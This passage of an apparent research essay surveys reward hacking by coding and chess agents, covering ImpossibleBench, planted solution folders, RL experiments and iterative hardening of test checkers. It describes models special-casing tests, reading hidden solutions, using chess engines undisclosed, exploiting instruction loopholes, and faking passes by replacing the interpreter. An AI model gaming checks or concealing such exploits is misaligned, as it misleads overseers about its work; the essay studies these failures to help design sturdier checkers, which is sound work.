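OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems, or three of 103. The repository tasks were longer, and they also let the models use tools such as a text editor, which the short problems did not. Exploits were generally more common when the tools were more elaborate.

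Some of the exploits leave little doubt that the model had noticed the contradiction. GPT-5 defined a type of value that equals any text it is compared with, so that it would satisfy a test requiring two different values. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how often a function had run and returned a different answer the second time. Other cases are less clear. One task was to make the web framework Django prefer new option names over deprecated ones, but the altered test required a deprecated name to take precedence. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred the deprecated name and called this backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse.

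ImpossibleBench mostly tests whether a model acts on an intent it has been told. How often models do so depends on the wording of the instruction. On the conflicting short problems, a stricter instruction cut GPT-5's exploit rate from 92% to 1%, but OpenAI's o3 still exploited 33% of the tasks. The loosest instruction asked the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which is impossible, so a model that exploited the tests was still following one of the two requests. But the next loosest instruction didn't ask the model to pass all the tests, and both models still exploited more than 85% of the tasks.

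The wording of the instruction mattered less on repository tasks. Replacing a loose instruction with the strict one lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, which lowered the rate more than stricter wording did for some models. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

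Flagging a faulty test serves the same purpose as a developer asking a colleague about it. GPT-5 could evidently recognise many of the faults, and it reported them once it could end the task by doing so. Verifiable-reward training seldom offers that option. Under all-or-nothing scoring like that in *Rufus-Air*, an attempt that stopped to report a contradictory test would score 0, while one that exploited the test would score 1.

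Zhong and colleagues also found more exploits on tasks whose original versions were easier. This seems to contradict the prediction that exploits concentrate on hard tasks, but that prediction assumes honest solutions become rarer as tasks get harder, and these tasks have no honest solutions at any difficulty. A model may also need to understand a large project before it can cheat.

### Newer models on the same tests

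Models newer than GPT-5 do not all behave better. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the altered short problems to three recent Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 1.7%. But in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) report rates of 78 to 100% on ImpossibleBench for four other 2026 models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Roth et al. do not state which instruction or which tasks they used, and either could account for much of the difference.

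Ghosh's experiments help distinguish a model's failure to understand intent from its failure to act on it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited 22 of 60 one-off problems under the standard instructions. Adding "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" reduced this to 1. Adding "This session is recorded" reduced it to 6, although that sentence does not describe what the function should do or which solutions are acceptable. If the model had exploited the tests only because it misunderstood the task, we would not expect the notice to help. The model presumably knew enough to solve the problems as intended, or to fail them honestly, and the notice changed what it did with that knowledge. Ghosh cautions that the data cannot show whether the notice made the model expect detection or made an existing norm more prominent.

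The models' own reports support the same conclusion. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the three models disclosed the special case in all 55 exploits. In one report, the model wrote that the code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned the special case in any of their 52 exploits before being asked. A cooperative developer who could not satisfy a test would normally say so without being asked.

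### "Your own ability"

In both of these studies, the text stated what the function should do. Chess experiments have tested less explicit requests. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine far stronger than any human player. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often hacked the set-up by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work.

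Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a more recent chess experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt said the test would measure "your ability to play chess" and to beat the best chess algorithms. A win scored 1, and a draw or a loss scored 0. The model used the engine Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never disclosed its use of Stockfish in its final output.

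Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the prompt as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or forbid any tool. In five games with this prompt, the model never used the engine, and it lost all five.

Hoang argues that the first reading was defensible. OpenAI trained the model to use tools, so "your ability" could reasonably include the tools in its environment, and the prompt listed a programming language and a chess library as available. On this view, the model failed to infer an unstated rule rather than breaking one it understood.

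This has some merit, because people use "ability" both ways. An accountant's ability to prepare a tax return includes using a spreadsheet. But a person taking a chess test would hardly think an engine was allowed, and Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves. The model's failure to mention the engine fits either explanation, since it might also have left this out if it had interpreted the test as allowing one.

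The change in behaviour does not show whether the model had originally misunderstood the request. A model that had misread "ability" would stop using the engine once it read the definition, but a model that had understood the request and exploited its vagueness might stop too. The original prompt therefore tests together whether the model understands the request and whether it acts on that understanding, and the definition mostly removes the uncertainty about understanding.

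The five losses are good evidence for the wider objection. The definition did not disable the engine, and the stated grading rewarded only a win, so a model that optimized only for the score would have kept using the engine. The tested model instead followed the clarified request and scored 0 every time. GenProg could not have done this, because only the tests affected what it kept.

Hoang also looked for the shortest wording that would work, trying 41 versions three times each and the five most promising ten times each. When "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability", the model still used the engine in one game out of ten. It used the engine in no games when the definition read only "Own reasoning." and in three when it read "Your own knowledge." A reader, Brendan Long, replied that this kind of search is possible only in an experiment, because someone with a real task needs to know in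 advance that the model will do what they mean and cannot try every phrasing.

That reply matters more for defect rates than whether the model's behavior was excusable. Most people would probably have read the request correctly, but an examiner who used it to learn how well the model plays chess would have received 20 useless results. Cooperative readers repair this kind of defect without noticing, but here it caused a failure in every run.

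### Instructions that do not name the exploit

Long's reply raises the question of whether a general request to respect the intent helps when its author cannot foresee the exploit. Roth and colleagues tested this by planting an exploit in 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic command-line tasks. They added a folder named "admin" that contained the reference solution and the tests. Software in the environment recorded whether an agent opened those files, so nobody had to judge its motives from a transcript, but this method misses every other kind of exploit.

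Each of five models tried every task under five sets of instructions. One set added nothing to the original task, and the other four ranged from a vague warning to an explicit ban.

| Model | Nothing added | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an unspecified information leak | Do not access solutions or tests | Do not read "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
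| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Mentioning an information leak, without saying where or what it was, brought it below 6%. These models therefore applied a warning to an exploit it did not name, as a cooperative reader would, but they did so unreliably when the warning was general. Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the most realistic case, since a designer who knew about the leak could close it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose after the general warning, but with fewer than 90 runs per condition, the increase could be due to chance.

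The rates with nothing added are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. A developer who found a reference solution among the project's files might well read it. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 did so, reported it, and offered to redo the work without the file if the user had wanted the task "solved blind". This resembles a question a developer would ask, although the model asked it after reading the file. Like the original chess prompt, this condition tests both whether the model knows the intent and whether it acts on it, while the explicit bans test almost only the latter.

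Some agents still looked for loopholes in the wording of their instructions. GLM-5.2, told not to read the contents of a folder, ran the scripts inside it and reasoned that the instruction had not forbidden running them. Claude Opus 5, warned about a leak, opened the reference solution to learn its method, which it treated as separate from the answer. Both had considered what the instruction covered before they circumvented it, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain their behavior.

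Agents opened the files more often on tasks that took longer to solve. This result fits the earlier prediction better than ImpossibleBench's results do, because opening a file is just as easy on a hard task. But agents did not always wait until they were stuck. Under the vague warning, half of the first exploits came in the first quarter of the run. Similarly, in Ghosh's results, 16 of the 55 exploits were in the model's first version of the program, before it had run any test.

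A model's willingness to act on the intent also varies with the kind of exploit. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on EvilGenie, where none exploited more than 2% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but had the lowest rate of the four on ImpossibleBench. A single measurement of w for a model therefore can't be applied to every specification.

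### Keeping the disposition under further training

The experiments so far have all studied finished models. Developers train these models both to follow instructions and to pass tests, so a low exploit rate could mean that the training to follow instructions held up against the training to pass tests. Newer versions do not always follow the user's intent more closely. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but occasionally worked around a restriction by overstating what the user had authorized. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the versions differ in many other ways.

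Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested that effect directly in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a set of written rules, including never to game an evaluation. To do this, they used documents about the rules, example answers that followed them, and reinforcement learning in which another model judged compliance. They then trained these copies and the original model in coding environments that rewarded exploits, and measured the results on altered tests from ImpossibleBench.

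The original model's exploit rate on the short problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the copies that had learned the rules also learned to exploit the tests. Khursheed and colleagues then devoted about a quarter of each training step to questions that rewarded following the rules, including questions about not gaming a measure, but this did not reduce the coding exploits. The rule against gaming a measure had little effect on coding even before the harmful training, when the copies exploited the altered repository tasks about as often as the original model did.

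The rules held up better on written tasks. Khursheed and colleagues also tested the copies on School of Reward Hacks, a set of written tasks that each state an exploitable scoring method, such as grading a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful". After training on the coding exploits, the copies still exploited these tasks only about half as often as the original model. The training had weakened their tendency to avoid exploits mainly on tasks where it rewarded exploiting.

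A second experiment suggests that the models remembered the rules but reinterpreted them to permit what training rewarded. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. In 92% of their harmful answers, the trained copies argued in their written reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers. In the terms used above, w fell much further than c. However, the experiment concerned harmful requests, and the reasoning behind a coding exploit may be different.

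Other researchers have found that good behaviour survives later reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that this may be because the later training in those studies did not reward the opposite. If so, the two sets of results are compatible, and a model keeps reading for intent for about as long as its checkers do not reward it for doing otherwise. Specification gaps would then be more harmful than a count of bad programs implies, since an exploit rewarded on one task could also make the model less cooperative on others.

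The experiment probably exaggerates how fast this happens. Every coding environment in it was exploitable, whereas an automated attacker found a gap in only 22% of the tasks in one audit of training environments. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters in a single model of modest size. The best evidence from a production model is still that o3 increasingly favoured its grader over its user during training.

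## From a defect rate to an expected exploit rate

No single multiplier converts a specification defect rate measured with human developers into the exploit rate to expect from an optimizer, because some kinds of defect become more harmful under an optimizer and others become less harmful.

### Which way each kind of defect errs

The table compares a failure rate measured among cooperative developers with what we should expect from an optimizer that faces the same defects.

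| Defect | Cooperative developers | Optimizer | The human rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement or weak test | Usually supply what is missing | Keeps whatever passes | Too low |
| Ambiguous wording | Usually choose the intended reading | Learns the reading that the tests reward | Possibly too high |
| Wrong requirement | Build the wrong thing, or query it | Builds the wrong thing | About right |
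| Contradictory or over-strict test | Complain | Fails, or finds an exploit | Hard to compare |

The case is clearest for missing requirements and weak tests. Shreshth Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* compared patches that had passed their tests with the official fixes. One of these patches, to a server that issues login tokens, removed the check for an encrypted connection. Most developers would keep that check without a written requirement.

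Ambiguity can also have the opposite effect. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised a widely used set of 731 programming tasks. One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac, using the name of an application's folder if its own name was unreadable. Two of the coding agents they tried reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". A model trained on this task would earn a reward only for "Sample", so it would tend to learn that reading despite the unclear instruction.

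This helps only if the tests express the intended reading, and testers can misread a sentence too. If the tests accept both readings, the ambiguity is a gap like any other.

A wrong requirement leads both developers and optimizers to deliver the wrong thing, but developers sometimes notice and object, so the human rate may still be slightly low. It can also be unclear which statement of the requirement is wrong. Rajan found 15 accepted patches that followed the task's description more closely than the official fix did. Whether those patches count as failures depends on whether the description or the fix expressed the intent. None of the audits discussed here measures how often optimizers fail because of ambiguous or wrong requirements, so these two rows of the table are based on reasoning alone.

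Contradictory and over-strict tests are common in coding benchmarks. In 141 of the 731 tasks, the main defect Dan and colleagues recorded was a test for something the instructions never stated, and in another 15 it was a contradiction between the instructions and the tests. People can report such a test, but an optimizer that never passes it gets no reward to learn from, and its failures look the same as failures on a task that is merely hard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one response, in which model-based judges decide whether each task that no attempt solved was difficult, underspecified or broken.

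An over-strict test is harmless to the intent only if no exploit can pass it. It rejects correct programs, which lowers h, the chance of an honest pass, and raises the exploit share e/(e + h). If no honest solution can pass, every pass is an exploit, as in ImpossibleBench. Similarly, when Dan and colleagues cut off network access, some agents that could not download a software library built a fake one, which passed in the agent's own environment but failed in a clean copy.

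The mix of defects varies so much that an overall defect rate is a poor guide to the exploit rate. Most of the failures that Frattini studied at Ericsson involved missing requirements, for which the rate measured with human developers is too low for an optimizer. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of their 731 tasks, but insufficient tests were the main reason for only 34 of these. In just over half of the 480, the main defect was in the grading set-up or the software environment.

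### A worked example

This example covers only gaps, and all its inputs are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 specifications, each with a test suite as its checker, and 100 of them have a gap that the checker admits. Cooperative developers deliver a program that falls into the gap in 2% of those cases:

100 × 0.02 = 2 failures

Now an optimizer takes their place. Of the 100 tasks with a gap, 70 are ones the model can solve honestly fairly often, and 30 are hard. The exploit shares are those of the easier and harder tasks in the earlier table on training, 0.2% and 91%. If the trained model delivers one passing program for each task, the expected number of exploits is

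70 × 0.002 + 30 × 0.91 ≈ 27 failures

The optimizer therefore fails about 14 times as often as the developers did. Nearly all of its failures are on the 30 hard tasks, and the other 70 together contribute 0.14 of a failure.

The best estimate of the optimizer's exploit rate is well above the developers' failure rate (2 per 1,000 specifications) but below the rate of all gaps (100 per 1,000).

It moves towards the higher figure if a model that learns an exploit on hard tasks starts using it on tasks it could have solved, as some models did after training on arithmetic puzzles. If this happened on every task with a gap, there would be 100 failures, 50 times as many as among developers.

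Suppose instead that someone inspects the checkers before training and closes 80% of the gaps, in the same proportion on easy and hard tasks. The optimizer then produces about 5.5 failures and the developers 0.4. Both counts are much lower than without inspection, but the optimizer still fails 14 times as often. Inspection would help less if it missed mainly the gaps in hard tasks. In the worst case, all 20 remaining gaps would be on hard tasks and cause about 18 failures.

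### Which inputs matter most

Let s be the share of tasks with a gap that are hard, x₁ the exploit share on hard tasks, x₂ the exploit share on the others, and u the chance that a developer falls into a given gap. The ratio of the optimizer's failures to the developers' is

ratio = [s × x₁ + (1 − s) × x₂] / u

The number of gaps determines how many failures to expect in total, but it cancels out of the ratio that measures how much the human rate understates them. The next table changes one input at a time.

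| Change to the example | Optimizer's failures | Ratio to developers' failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 14 |
| Exploit share on easier tasks is 2%, not 0.2% | 29 | 14 |
| 10 of the tasks are hard, not 30 | 9 | 5 |
| Exploits are 100 times rarer before training | 3 | 1.4 |
| Developers fall into 28% of gaps, not 2% | 27 | 1 |

The exploit share on easier tasks hardly matters at these levels. The rate at which developers fail because of gaps matters most, and nobody has measured it. The 2% in the example resembles the one or two serious issues per hundred ambiguous requirements in the cancelled Dutch project, and the 28% is the share of ambiguities that German students did not interpret correctly, so both figures concern ambiguity rather than gaps. If developers failed because of gaps at the students' rate, they would do no better than the optimizer.

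The expected exploit rate also depends heavily on the model's tendency to exploit, which changes quickly. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined attempts that had passed the original SWE-Bench Pro tests. They compared pairs of models from the same company on tasks both models had passed, and counted a task as exploited if any passing attempt on it was an exploit. The rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

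The tasks and tests all came from the same benchmark, so a conversion factor calculated for one model could be badly wrong for its successor. Luo and colleagues caution that the models did not all have the same network access, which could explain part of the change. The fall in exploits also does not imply an equal rise in honest solutions, because a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it instead. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and 12 of those were tasks Fable 5 had exploited.

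Researchers have measured how common gaps are better than anything else in the formula, but the result depends on which model searches for them. Rajan's attacker found gaps in 22% of tasks using Claude Sonnet 4, and in an average of 58% over three runs using Sonnet 5.5. Some of the differences from the official fixes may be harmless. If we count only differences on inputs that the task description mentions, the rates fall to 8% for Sonnet 4 and 22% for Sonnet 5.5. The example's 10% is plausible for a set of training tasks, though it could easily be too low.

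Rajan also estimated the final result, the share of accepted patches that are wrong. The patches came from three public collections of training data, which included them because they passed the tests. Rajan ran each patch alongside the official fix, and language models reviewed the cases where the results differed. They judged 6.9% of 873 patches wrong in one collection, 5.4% of 485 in the second and 2.3% of 384 in the third.

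The example's rate of 27 failures per 1,000 specifications, or 2.7%, falls within that range, but this only weakly supports the example's inputs. Most of the wrong patches in the third collection were incomplete repairs or broke something else, rather than deliberate exploits. The models that wrote these patches also may not have been trained on the same tests. No person checked the reviewers' verdicts, and a second model reviewing the first collection classed more patches as wrong.

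The example also treats each gap as belonging to a single specification. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the same environment where the agent had worked. Dan and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED" and score full marks without touching the program it was supposed to repair. A flaw like this in shared grading code can add a gap to hundreds of specifications, and an inspector who reads only each task's own tests would not find it.

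### Finding gaps by attack

Checkers have an advantage over most project documents because a machine can run them. A developer can therefore use an optimizer to look for gaps in a checker before training, and patch any it finds.

This finds gaps that review misses. Before Terminal-Bench 2.0 was released, people and language models reviewed its 89 tasks and searched them for exploits. Within months, users had filed over 50 defect reports. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined these reports with records of earlier attempts and reviews by language models, and identified 28 tasks that needed repair. In 16 of them, the instructions did not match the tests.

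Many of the repairs let honest solutions pass. On five tasks, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to over 50% because the old tests had rejected valid work. But in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three models to cheat on the original 89 tasks, and the models found exploits for 47. The 28 and the 47 measure different things, and only the 47 is close to a count of gaps.

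SWE-Bench Pro shows the same thing after a much more labor-intensive review. Dan and colleagues employed 23 engineers for 404 hours in total. The engineers wrote no new tests and usually discarded a task if they judged its tests insufficient, which left 642 tasks. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 of these and found exploits for 23. One patch replaced a program that rewrites database queries with a table of 16 entries, one for each query in the tests. Another implemented a security option by rejecting only the two inputs used in the tests.

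Rajan counted a patch as an exploit only if it failed an additional test that the official solution passed, so the counted exploits are unlikely to be valid solutions that the attacker mislabelled. Another 35 tasks accepted patches whose correctness remained unclear.

This method needs a way to recognise exploits, and these audits used the official solution for that. When Rajan asked Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches without showing it the official fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed matched the official fix except for trivial textual differences. An auditor who counted every pass as an exploit would have wrongly reported those 28 as gaps.

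New software has no official solution to compare with. An attack can produce surprising programs, but someone still has to judge whether they violate the intent, which may include things nobody has thought about yet. Chechik, Kang and colleagues write in *Specification Engineering*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, that little is understood about what makes a specification correct or how to check that it reflects what a user wants.

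### Whether patching converges

Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi used an agent to search its training tasks for exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* describes using the agent's findings to improve the environments, then running it again until it could find no successful exploit in any of them. This result depends on the agent's ability to find exploits, so a different model, or the same model after further training, might find more.

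Zeng and colleagues tested this by having a weaker model repair the checker and stronger models evaluate the repairs. They first moved the tests into a separate environment, where agents could not tamper with them directly. GPT-5.6 Luna then alternated between attacking the checker and repairing it, for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the share of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Opus 5 exploited in at least one of three attempts, with and without access to the checker's code.

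| Stage | Checker hidden | Checker visible |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 87.3% | 100% |
| Tests moved to a separate environment | 47.1% | 99.0% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 28.4% | 84.3% |
| After 5 rounds | 19.6% | 79.4% |
| After 10 rounds | 18.6% | 74.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 17.6% | 71.6% |

With the checker hidden, most of the improvement came early. The last ten rounds reduced the number of exploitable tasks from 20 to 18, so the number seems to level off well above zero. With the checker visible, the rate was still falling after 15 rounds, but Opus 5 could exploit 73 of the 102 tasks.

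A model in training usually cannot read the checker, but it makes far more than three attempts across its tasks, and each score gives it some information about what the checker accepts. Its ability to find exploits may well lie between the hidden-checker and visible-checker columns. In the worked example, the hidden-checker results correspond to closing 80% of the gaps, which leaves about 5.5 failures, compared with only 28% and about 20 failures for the visible-checker results.

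Convergence also depends on the kind of task. The same approach reduced Opus 5's success with a hidden checker from 98% to zero on 53 tasks that involved speeding up GPU programs, and from 99% to 50% on 155 automatically generated command-line tasks.

Alternating attacks and repairs worked better than making one repair after many attacks. Zeng and colleagues tested the single repair by collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and basing the repair on all of them. With the checker hidden, Opus 5 could still exploit 38% of the tasks, compared with 18% when attacks and repairs alternated. In one task, the attacker disabled a function that the tests used to compare answers. The repair introduced a new comparison function, which the next attack overwrote, and this second weakness could be found only by attacking the repaired version.

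A repair can also block one route to an exploit but leave another open. Luo and colleagues describe a task in which an agent could read protected material in the project's history. A repair blocked access to the history, and the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed the copy, the agent did not reach the protected material in any of the new attempts. They reasonably conclude that repeating the old exploit is not enough to test a repair.

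In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of repair during training. They trained a model to work in teams of agents. Although they had audited the 147 environments beforehand, during the run they made 305 fixes to 114 code repositories containing environments. Every one to three days, they searched 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for suspicious behaviour. The most widespread fault, found in 60 environments, was feedback that revealed part of the answer, such as the names of hidden tests.

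In one set of tasks, the official fixes had been removed from the projects' histories. A later audit showed that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

Another task was to write a C compiler. The checker also used altered versions of the visible test programs, with different variable names and spacing, to catch agents that only stored the right outputs. One agent stored the outputs in a table that ignored names and spacing, and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. When Zarov and colleagues made deeper alterations, such as adding redundant brackets, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs. They think the only complete fix is to use new programs for every test run, because there would be no fixed set of outputs to store.

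This suggests that convergence depends on what a patch removes. A patch that blocks one lookup table leaves room for a better one, but a checker that generates new inputs removes the advantage of using any table. Similarly, running the tests in a clean environment blocks many kinds of tampering without anyone having to list them. These repairs help less with missing requirements, because someone still has to supply the correct outputs.

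Patching can also make a checker reject honest work. Zeng and colleagues accepted a repair only if it kept the task's substantive checks, known good solutions still passed, and a fresh attempt at the task succeeded. With these safeguards, Opus 5 solved the tasks honestly in 91% of attempts after 15 rounds, close to the original 93%. Patching without them also reduced the number of exploits that worked, but it made the checkers too strict, and the figure fell to 71%.

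The danger is greater when language models write new tests and nobody runs them against a correct solution. Rajan found that 65 of 105 such tests rejected the official fix. After adding that check, and a second one that each test rejects the patch it was written to catch, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training collection.

Even a good repair may not last, because the software around a checker changes. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of the 28 defective Terminal-Bench tasks had broken without anyone editing them, because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since the benchmark's release.
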